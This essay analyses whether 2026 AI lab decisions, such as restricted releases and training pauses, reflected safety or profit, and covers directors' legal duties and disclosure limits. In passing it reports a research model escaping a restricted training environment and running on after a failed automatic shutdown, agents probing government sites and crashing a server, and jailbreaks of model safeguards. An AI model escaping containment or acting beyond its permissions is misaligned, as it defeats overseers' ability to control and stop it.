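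There is also a reason to give "both" a starting probability above one-third. Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill at hacking to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Larger models tend to be more capable and need more computing power to run, so the same increase in size could make a model more dangerous to release and harder to serve. If so, labs will often face the two problems together.

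How Anthropic restricted the model is more informative about its motive than the restriction itself. A company that is only short of computers can ration access by price, usage limits or a waiting list, and has little reason to care who its customers are. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan and said openly that it was protecting capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Anthropic instead chose users by who they were and what they would do with the model. It also promised them up to $100 million in free usage, which is an odd choice if the aim is to earn as much as possible from scarce capacity.

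That is moderately good evidence that fear of misuse shaped the decision. It isn't conclusive, because the partners included some of the world's largest buyers of software, and a company with little capacity might well want to offer them its best model first. The price is little help in identifying the motive. After the free credits, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The models that Anthropic released in June cost $10 and $50 for the same amounts. Anthropic may have lowered the price because serving the model had become cheaper, because it now wanted more customers, or both.

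On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. Both run on the same model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but Fable has filters that send risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

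The June release fits the security explanation fairly well. In April, Anthropic said wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and in June it released the model with safeguards. Penn admitted that the filters would block some harmless requests at first, which makes the product worse for some customers. Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions never used the weaker model. The filters therefore can't have saved much computing, so a shortage of computers doesn't explain them. Anthropic could still have added them mainly to protect itself from blame.

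But a lab that had been waiting for more computers might also have released the model in June, and it would have needed filters by then if only to keep its April warnings credible. The fact that the danger took only two months to manage is weaker evidence than it seems that the danger was overstated, because the time needed to build a safeguard depends more on the difficulty of the engineering than on the size of the danger. Soon after the release, users found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government responded with an export-control order. The users' success is relevant to whether Anthropic was right to be confident in June, but it reveals little about why the company held the model back in April.

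To tell whether fear of misuse or a shortage of computers delayed the release, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic would have done if one problem had gone away before the other. If internal forecasts from March showed enough computers for a general release and the company still held back, fear of misuse would have been enough to cause the delay. If the filters were ready in April and the release waited for new hardware, the shortage would have caused at least part of the delay. Records of when Anthropic started building the filters, and of how much capacity it had reserved for a public launch, would help more than another statement from Amodei. The records would have to date from before the argument started, since people remember their reasons differently once they have had to defend them.

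### OpenAI's two training pauses

A training pause looks like a better signal of motive than a restricted release, because a lab that stops training falls behind competitors that don't. OpenAI paused training twice in late summer 2026.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning and gave two reasons, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the halt applied to the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while staff used smaller runs to study how the models behaved.

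OpenAI did not always give the two reasons equal weight. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Under the safety framework, the Critical label also committed OpenAI to halting development, so a lab that cared only about its reputation might have paused too, to avoid openly breaking its own rule.

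The earlier choice to apply the label may therefore be more informative than the pause. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. Its leaders could probably have asked for more tests before reaching that conclusion, and a lab indifferent to safety would have been tempted to. But announcing that a forthcoming model may be among the best in the world at hacking also advertises it.

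How much OpenAI lost by pausing is hard to establish. It wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. Experts who spoke to *Fortune* put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company with quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, a figure that *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) takes from reports of what investors had learned. OpenAI probably lost more from the delay. Altman said that the company still expected to release new models soon but that the slowdown would affect later ones. Outsiders will never know when those later models would otherwise have appeared.

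OpenAI's commercial position makes the motive for its pause harder to judge. Liu reports that investors were disappointed with its growth, that its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that Anthropic was earning far more. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep training, so a voluntary pause would be convincing evidence of concern about safety because the company would lose money by it. But it also has strong reasons to find a respectable explanation if its training is going badly. Some of the internet users Liu quotes suspected this, and wondered whether labs would start blaming safety for disappointing training runs.

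Their suspicion matters because a pause is convincing when it stops a healthy run, which is expensive. Stopping a failing run costs little and may even save money. Suppose a lab with a safety worry would pause with probability 0.6, as in the earlier example, and a lab with a failing run would pause with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. Seeing the pause would then raise an observer's belief in the safety explanation from 50% to only about 55%. Whether the pause is good evidence depends on whether the run was healthy, which the people whose motives are in question know but observers don't.

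Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another motive. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, but argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If OpenAI paused to keep researchers who were worried about safety, the decision was about both safety and staffing.

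Anthropic paused more quietly. On 14 August it said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the company disclosed around the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. On Bénabou and Tirole's reasoning, an undisclosed pause should be more convincing than an announced one, because it earns no praise while it lasts. But Anthropic may always have expected to disclose the pause, and OpenAI's two-week pause was also over by the time the public heard of it.

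OpenAI's second pause went further, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

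The timing of the announcement invited suspicion. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Commentators interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that the company would give its competitors time to catch up, and thought that public relations might have played a part. OpenAI later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. If those dates are right, the pause began about five days before the bad publicity, so the publicity can't have caused the pause, though it may have determined when OpenAI announced it. The order that stopped the training runs is presumably dated, so this dispute would be easy to settle.

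Other evidence from September is mixed. OpenAI said it would abandon the run that had produced the escaped model and start a new one with better alignment training. That looks like a large sacrifice, but a lab would also abandon a run that had failed for ordinary technical reasons. Siddiqui describes another possible motive. Earlier that month, customers were using so much computing on Astra that OpenAI had to turn away new Pro subscribers. A training pause could free computers for paying customers, at least where the same machines can both train models and serve customers.

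The breadth of the pause and the conditions for ending it count against both alternatives. A lab that wanted to hide one bad run would have no need to stop evaluating its other models. A lab that needed more capacity for customers would have little reason to tie the restart to additional adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. About two weeks before the pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also publicly called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). The remark was easy to make, but he can't have made it up to explain an incident that had not happened yet.

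Safety therefore seems more likely to have been the main reason for the September pause. The case that it was also the main reason in August is a little weaker in that the pause was narrower, but stronger in that Hugging Face is a separate company, so OpenAI could not have invented the breach. Nobody has produced evidence of a failing run in either month, but outsiders would probably have seen the same things if there had been one.

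The run's records could settle much of the question. Training produces a continuous log of how well a model is learning, so someone with access could check whether progress had stalled before the pause. They could also compare the abandoned run with its replacement. If OpenAI changed only the safeguards and the alignment training, that would support its account. If it also changed the model's size or the methods meant to make it more capable, that would strengthen the case that the run had failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that training restarted after the company tightened its security, as OpenAI had promised, but an ordinary technical problem could have delayed the restart for just as long.

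### Could the people inside tell?

Access to a lab's records would help the public identify the motive for a decision only if the people who made it had separable reasons. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's beliefs and business interests have grown together. He thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe that they are unusually alert to the dangers of superintelligence, though he has some sympathy for the cynics who see its warnings as marketing. In his account, this belief keeps leading them to policies that are also good for business.

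Thompson gives several examples from the launch of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic started keeping data on all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said this was to catch people getting around the safeguards. It also said it would not train on the data, but Thompson thinks it eventually will because the data are so valuable. Anthropic also planned to make Fable less helpful, without telling users, when they were using it to develop competing frontier models. It said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and it expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Thompson points out that the policy would also have hindered Anthropic's competitors.

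If he is right, even an honest insider might be unable to say which motive was decisive. She could sincerely say that Anthropic would have kept the data even if they had been commercially worthless, because the safety argument convinces her. It is harder for her to say whether the argument would have convinced her if it had been bad for the company. She can't find out by examining her reasons for the decision, because the question is how she came to hold them. Bénabou and Tirole's model also allows for people being unsure of their own motives. People in the model forget their past motives and judge themselves by what they did, so a person whose good deeds have always been well rewarded can't learn much about her own character from them.

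Thompson's account can explain almost any evidence. When a policy makes money, he attributes it to what he calls an economic or data imperative. When Anthropic risked losing a customer by insisting on limits to how the US Department of War could use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, he took this as a sign that the company wants the final say over AI. Because his account fits both profitable and unprofitable acts, neither gives it much support. Testing it would require saying in advance what Anthropic would do if safety conflicted with its interests, including its interest in power. In the case of the data policy, it would support Thompson's prediction if Anthropic began training on the retained data and cited safety as the reason. Giving the data to an independent custodian would count against his prediction, because the company would keep the protection against misuse but give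 up the commercial benefit.

The match between a lab's beliefs and its profits may also be a result of selection. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough, so they held that belief before they had a business for it to serve. Other people with equally sincere beliefs may have started companies that failed because those beliefs were bad for business, and analysts don't write about those companies. We would therefore expect the labs that survive and grow large to hold profitable beliefs, even if nobody had ever changed a belief to make money.

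Insiders can sometimes separate the motives. Sutskever did so in 2023, when he ranked competition above safety as a reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret. Anthropic's staff must have done something similar when the company reversed its plan to weaken Fable's answers secretly, because it kept the restriction for safety but decided that safety did not require hiding it. The company now tells users when it hands their requests to the weaker model.

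Thompson's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests a different worry. He describes OpenAI as a company that was at war with itself after ChatGPT's success and lost many people to Anthropic, where he sees talent, mission and business as aligned. Colleagues who disagree make each other state their reasons, and some of them later talk. The public knows as much as it does about Altman's dismissal because people inside OpenAI fell out over it. If nearly all of a lab's staff share its leaders' convictions, its decisions may be better or worse, but fewer people will have a reason to record an explanation that differs from the leaders' own.

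## Does the reason matter if the decision can be judged by its results?

If even insiders can't always tell which of their motives was decisive, outsiders might do better to stop asking about motives. A health inspector can check the temperature of a restaurant's fridge without knowing whether the chef cares about the customers or only fears a fine.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) asked the world to judge OpenAI, and all other AI developers, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He wrote this on 9 September, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. By his standard, appointing a respected safety researcher is not evidence that a lab is safe.

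There are good reasons to judge a lab's decisions by their results. People who agree on every fact about a training pause can still disagree about why it happened, whereas whether the lab ran its monitors has a factual answer. Any lab can write a sincere-sounding statement, and most regulation works by giving companies selfish reasons to behave well. If a lab monitors its models only because it fears a fine, the monitoring catches as much as it would if the lab's leaders had thought of it themselves. And if Lévesque is right that the leading labs profess nearly the same mission and all put money first, their declared purposes were never much use for predicting what they would do.

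Governments can also sue over conduct without proving a motive. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, after assuring the public that it kept strict control. These unproven allegations don't depend on whether OpenAI was greedy, hurried or careless, but they do depend on what it knew, which nobody can work out from the damage alone.

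### What results leave out

Suppose two labs hold back equally dangerous models, one because it fears misuse and the other because it is short of computers. The results are the same at first, but once both labs open new data centres, the second no longer has a reason to wait and may release its model. A regulator deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint would want to know each lab's reason before the data centres opened.

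The public could judge a lab by its conduct if the record were long enough. If a lab had given up large profits for safety ten times, few people would need to see the minutes of its meetings. But a lab rarely faces a clear choice between safety and profit, and its leaders, models and finances may all have changed by the next one. Anyone who uses such a record to predict what a lab will do is also inferring its reasons, so the reasons still matter.

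Results come too late when the harm is rare and severe. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that these numbers expressed a subjective belief. Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that the three-year risk is 15% and that it is a tenth of that, 1.5%. Three years pass without a catastrophe. That outcome had a probability of 0.85 on the higher estimate and 0.985 on the lower one, so her probability for the lower estimate should now be

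0.985 / (0.985 + 0.85) ≈ 0.54.

After three years of perfect results, her estimate has risen from 50% to 54%. She would have learned much more from a catastrophe, but if Christiano is right that it would be irreversible, nobody could use the lesson. A single lab accounts for only part of the risk, so its clean record is even weaker evidence.

Christiano's standard partly avoids this problem because it covers behaviour as well as results, and he also wants developers to share evidence about the risks and how well their precautions work. Near misses help too, since they happen more often than catastrophes. But outsiders can judge only the behaviour they hear about. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline of the months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation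 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The company disclosed the attack on 21 July.

An outsider who applied Christiano's standard to OpenAI on 1 July would have found nothing wrong with the evaluation, because nothing about it was public. The advice of 27 June is public now, but it is hard to assess without knowing what it was based on. The staff may have had good evidence that the activity was harmless, or they may not have investigated much. The nonprofit specialist Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public". This lack of disclosure makes conduct inside a lab nearly as hard to check as motives.

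### Duties that depend on reasons

At OpenAI, the reasons for a decision can also determine whether the directors met their legal duty. On safety and security issues, the October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The terms that the Delaware Department of Justice announced include the same duty and add that directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

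Two directors could vote to delay a model for different reasons. One thinks criminals would misuse it, while the other thinks a launch would make more money after the next share sale. Their votes have the same result, but only the first director has complied with the duty.

The duty extends to "all actions and decisions" of the Safety and Security Committee's members, as Not For Private Gain points out, so it should apply to anything the committee takes up. The wording doesn't mention the executives who make most release decisions. The mission is also broad enough to allow financial arguments. A director could sincerely argue that OpenAI must release a model to earn the revenue that keeps it ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead is how it will benefit humanity. That director would have considered only the mission, but someone reading the minutes couldn't tell whether the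 argument was sincere.

Public benefit corporations normally follow a different rule. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's directors have this duty, so they must consider money even on safety questions, where OpenAI's directors must ignore it. If both boards held back a model partly from fear of misuse and partly to protect revenue, Anthropic's directors would have fulfilled their duty, but OpenAI's would arguably have breached theirs.

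The statute does not fix how much each interest should count. The Fletcher School notes that the board decides how to weigh them and what to report about the benefits and harms. Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, argued in *Back to Basics* (2026) that a board that can justify any decision by citing competing interests "becomes accountable to no one". She was defending the ordinary corporation's focus on stockholders, but her objection applies equally to the balancing duty. OpenAI's rule avoids this problem by allowing only one purpose, benefit to humanity, although that is much harder to measure than a share price.

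### When a court will examine a board's reasons

Courts seldom examine a board's reasons, even when the board's duty depends on them. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that directors have acted properly. A judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. Directors usually fail the due care requirement only if they are grossly negligent. The rule applies even to decisions that turn out badly, and it covers hiring and firing executives.

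A Delaware judge therefore looks into a board's motives only if there is reason to doubt the directors' loyalty or good faith. The judge doesn't evaluate the board's results, as Christiano would, or decide whether its reasons were good. "Equity polices the actor, not the act," Will said, referring to the court's power to look beyond technical compliance with the law. Will defends the rule on the grounds that judges aren't business experts, and that directors who could be sued over every failed bet would stop making bold ones. This argument is good when the losses fall on investors who chose to make the bet, but it is less persuasive for an AI lab, where much of the risk may fall on people who never agreed to bear it.

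The financial motive outsiders most often suspect may not legally count as a conflict of interest. Under the public benefit statute, owning the company's shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict in decisions that balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and other interests, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director who owns a lot of a lab's stock could therefore vote to release a risky model and still count as disinterested.

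*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors, issued on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, urgently needed cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee of directors that approved the deal hadn't looked hard enough for a better one.

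The judge dismissed the case. The statute protects directors who have no conflicting interest, inform themselves, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the judge took the last condition to rule out only waste, where the company receives essentially nothing in return. The stockholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested. To show that the directors were uninformed, the stockholders had to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, but the stockholders had complained only about the price. Cooley (2026) points out that MPower won because the stockholders never properly alleged a failure to balance those interests, not because the record showed that the directors had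 balanced them.

An investor who sued a lab for wasting money on a training pause would probably lose for the same reason, and so might one whose only complaint was that the board had ignored safety. The judge did not decide whether a stricter standard applies when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands, but a pause or a model release doesn't change who controls the company.

Few people can bring such a case or see the records that would support it. The table combines the public benefit statute, the attorneys general's terms for OpenAI, and the inspection rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*.

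| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any stockholder | Inspect board minutes and the materials directors received | Needs a proper purpose; the company can impose confidentiality and redact unrelated passages |
| Stockholders who together own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | Sue over the balancing duty | The statute protects informed, disinterested directors |
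| A director | Inspect the company's records | The purpose must relate to the director's role |
| California's attorney general | Meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter; take disputes over the 2025 agreement to court | The agreement covers only OpenAI |
| The general public | Read what the company publishes | Directors owe the public no duty under the benefit provisions |

Shareholders need a much smaller stake to sue at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, $2 million worth should be enough. OpenAI is still private, so shareholders there would need 2% of the company. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's 26% stake at close to $200 billion, which would make 2% worth about $15 billion. Even Ilya Sutskever, who testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion, would need other shareholders to join him.

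Stockholders' right to inspect company records has also narrowed. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that Delaware amended the law in March 2025 to cover mainly formal documents, leaving out informal email. Much of the evidence about Altman's dismissal came from screenshots and a disappearing email, records of a kind that stockholders would now struggle to obtain.

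The public's best legal representatives are the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are, in the Department of Justice's words, "all of humanity". But to enforce the mission-only duty, an attorney general would still have to find out what the directors had considered. The California agreement requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for those reports to cover when and how the safety committee has used its powers.

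### Disclosing grounds instead of motives

It is easier to establish what information directors had than what they privately wanted. A lab can disclose its motives, meaning why it cared about something, or its grounds, meaning the evidence its decision makers had, the options they considered, and what would have led them to choose differently.

Since the MPower ruling, Cooley has advised boards to record at the time, in their minutes and materials, how they informed themselves and weighed each interest. This advice is meant to win lawsuits, so the minutes may make the board's deliberation look more careful than it was. Other dated copies of the test results and forecasts that directors saw usually exist, and the people who wrote them could contradict a false account, but there is no such independent record of a director's motives.

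The lab that is holding back a model could disclose that its leaders had seen tests of the model's hacking ability and a forecast of computing capacity, and that they had considered a general release, restricted access and a delay. It could also say that they would have released the model if its filters had passed a particular test, even if that meant rationing access. This last statement is the most useful because later events can contradict it. If the filters pass and the lab still waits, it probably had another reason for holding the model back. Outsiders can therefore check the lab's stated reason against its behaviour, as Christiano wants.

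Such a statement is worth much less if the lab makes it afterwards. Its leaders may also be wrong about what they would have done, especially if they have never had to give up much money for safety. And the condition may never arise.

The same approach would have helped in November 2023. OpenAI's directors could have set out which of Altman's statements they believed were false, what evidence they had checked, whether they had considered a warning or a formal inquiry, and whether any one episode would have been enough to dismiss him. Readers could then have judged whether the case for dismissal was strong enough, even without knowing how much Sutskever's resentment or Toner's fear of losing her seat had influenced the decision.

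Directors usually see only what managers send them, so even an honest account of what they based a decision on can mislead. This matters most for safety reasons in the broad sense, where the worry is that the information is unreliable. The account should therefore include what the decision makers asked for and did not get. If a safety committee approves a model with half its questions unanswered, an account that lists only the test results it received will make the decision look better founded than it was.

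## What stops directors and staff from explaining a decision?

A board that wants to publish the reasons for a decision will probably hear objections from its lawyers. Some rules forbid directors or staff to speak without permission. Others allow them to speak but expose them to a lawsuit or a financial loss, a risk they can decide is worth taking.

The table lists the main constraints in the United States.

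| Constraint | Whom it binds | Who can lift it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board confidentiality | Current and former directors | The current board; a court that orders testimony | Bars speech |
| Privilege | The company's lawyers | The company, through its current board | Bars the lawyers from speaking; makes publication risky for the company |
| Defamation law | Anyone who accuses someone else | The accused person, by agreeing not to sue | Makes speech risky |
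| Share-offering rules | The company and those who speak for it | Nobody, though the limits ease after the sale | Bar promotion; make other statements risky |
| Trade secret law | Directors, staff and contractors | The company | Bars disclosure |
| Government secrecy | Officials, and sometimes the company | The government | Varies with the order |
| Employment and exit agreements | Staff who sign them | The company | Bar speech, sometimes on pain of losing shares |

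### The four days in November 2023

Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which generally includes keeping the board's discussions confidential. A director can't waive that duty alone, but a board can vote to publish an account of its discussions. The four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority, so until the settlement they could have authorised a full explanation. After Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, they would have needed permission from a new board that had just taken Altman back.

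So confidentiality may explain why the former directors said little in the following months, but not why they said so little in the first four days. Another kind of legal pressure may have contributed. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) recounts Toner's interview with *The Wall Street Journal* that December. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal duties of care and loyalty) unless she resigned immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic.

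The lawyer's argument had some basis. In an analysis of the affair, the law firm Foley & Lardner wrote that directors of a Delaware nonprofit owe largely the same duties as those of an ordinary company. Toner maintained that even the destruction of OpenAI might be consistent with its mission, but the firm doubted that the law allowed directors to serve the interests of "all of humanity" and disregard those of the company's investors and employees. But the firm saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally, so a judge would probably have presumed that the directors had acted properly.

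Although the lawyer wanted Toner to resign rather than keep quiet, a director who expects to be sued has a reason to publish very little, because a plaintiff can quote whatever she writes. The law firm Foley & Lardner thought the board had worded its post of 17 November with such a defence in mind, and read the phrase "deliberative review process" as an attempt to show that the directors had met their duty of care. That would explain why the post described a procedure and a conclusion but gave no evidence.

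The directors have explained only part of their silence. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" explains only the secrecy before the vote. In her December interview, Toner declined to discuss what had led to the firing. She said it was a matter of trust and not of AI safety, and wrote on X that the decision was "about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Supervising the company is close to a safety reason in the broad sense, but Toner was presumably using "safety" in the narrow sense. When her podcast interview came out in May 2024, she described it as her first long interview since the investigation closed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She may have been waiting for WilmerHale's lawyers to finish.

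### Privilege over an investigation

Boards like to hire law firms for internal investigations because attorney-client privilege then protects the findings. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained this in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), and added that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

A company risks waiving the privilege if it publishes its lawyers' work. Suppose it releases their full report, and someone who is suing it then asks for the interview notes behind the report, arguing that the company can't publish the favourable parts of its lawyers' work and keep the rest secret. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff can use the notes as evidence. A short summary reduces this risk, because it reveals less of what the lawyers heard and thought.

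Privilege protects what a client and its lawyers tell each other, but not the underlying facts. If a chief executive misled a director at a meeting in June, the meeting doesn't become privileged because a lawyer asks about it in December. The company could still describe the meeting if its board agreed to lift its own confidentiality. Privilege was therefore a good reason for OpenAI to withhold WilmerHale's interview notes and legal analysis, but a weaker reason not to say, in its own words, whether Altman had given the old board false information.

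The privilege belongs to the company, so whoever is running the company decides whether to waive it. After the settlement, that meant Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley could not have released WilmerHale's work even if they had thought it would vindicate them.

OpenAI also had reasons to be open. Regulators were already looking at its partnership with Microsoft, and James Park, a law professor at UCLA, told Bloomberg Law that secrecy might suggest the company had something to hide. OpenAI's published summary was a compromise between de Bretteville's advice and Park's.

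### Accusing someone of dishonesty

Defamation law makes it dangerous to publish a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. This is a particular problem when someone is dismissed for lying, because the explanation is itself an accusation.

In the United States, a public figure such as Altman who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. That would have given the directors a reasonable defence, but not a secure one. Sutskever's memo relied largely on Murati's account, which he had not checked, and a lawyer reviewing the memo before publication would have asked why. The board's phrase, "not consistently candid", is vaguer and closer to an opinion than a specific accusation, so it would have been harder to attack in court.

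Witnesses generally can't be sued for defamation over their testimony. Murati could tell the jury, without risking a lawsuit from Altman, that she hadn't believed his account of the safety review, though knowingly lying would have been a crime. A court can also order a former director to answer questions despite board confidentiality. These rules help explain why Musk's lawsuit produced so much more detail than anyone had volunteered.

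### Investors and trade secrets

A company preparing to sell shares to the public may not promote them outside its prospectus, and investors can sue over any misleading statement, so lawyers often tell executives to say as little as possible. The rules still allow factual statements about the business. In June 2026, after filing confidentially for its share sale, Anthropic published long technical accounts of a dispute with the US government.

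Once a lab's shares are trading, securities law can discourage it from giving false explanations as well as full ones. If the lab said it had paused training for safety reasons when it had really stopped a failing run, it might be misleading investors about its products. It could avoid that risk by giving both reasons or none.

OpenAI was a private company in November 2023, but its staff were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a company valuation of $86 billion. According to Foley & Lardner, Altman's dismissal derailed the sale until he returned. The directors would have had reason to be careful about what they told the buyers, but it is unknown whether this affected their wording.

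Trade secret law bars directors, staff and contractors from revealing valuable information that the company keeps confidential, such as training methods or the size of a model. The company itself can reveal this information. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this protection doesn't cover telling a journalist. A lab can usually explain a decision without revealing a trade secret, but this is harder when the reason is technical. For example, an engineer could hardly show that a training run was failing without describing the run.

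### An order whose reasons Anthropic did not know

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. It almost certainly did this because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to deny access to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. But Anthropic could not explain why the government had given the order.

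The US government's letter did not give specific details of its national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic considered this jailbreak narrow. As the company understood it, users asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

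The order was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or explain itself to anyone else.

The letter became public within a few days. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described this on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Anthropic's description was accurate in that Lutnick named a kind of danger without giving evidence for it. But people who read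 only the company's post would not have known that the letter mentioned foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns users from a defined set of countries, while his order covered foreign nationals from every country. He also didn't explain which military uses he had in mind.

More details became public after the two sides had negotiated. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities.

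In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered questions from a House of Representatives committee. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

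Anthropic says researchers at the same centre agree that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the order. If so, the government's technical experts may have been less worried than its officials. But very strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and the researchers may have formed their view after 12 June.

Outsiders could also suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. Stratechery noted at the time that White House officials suggested Anthropic's leaders had been too casual about legitimate security concerns. Members of Congress weren't much better informed than the public. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which a group of them sent to Lutnick on 18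 June, describes the order from "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts.

The letter's confidentiality didn't stop Anthropic from speaking, since the company announced the order the same day and disputed it in detail. But it didn't know enough to explain the order. Classified information would have restricted the company more, because it could face criminal penalties for passing it on.

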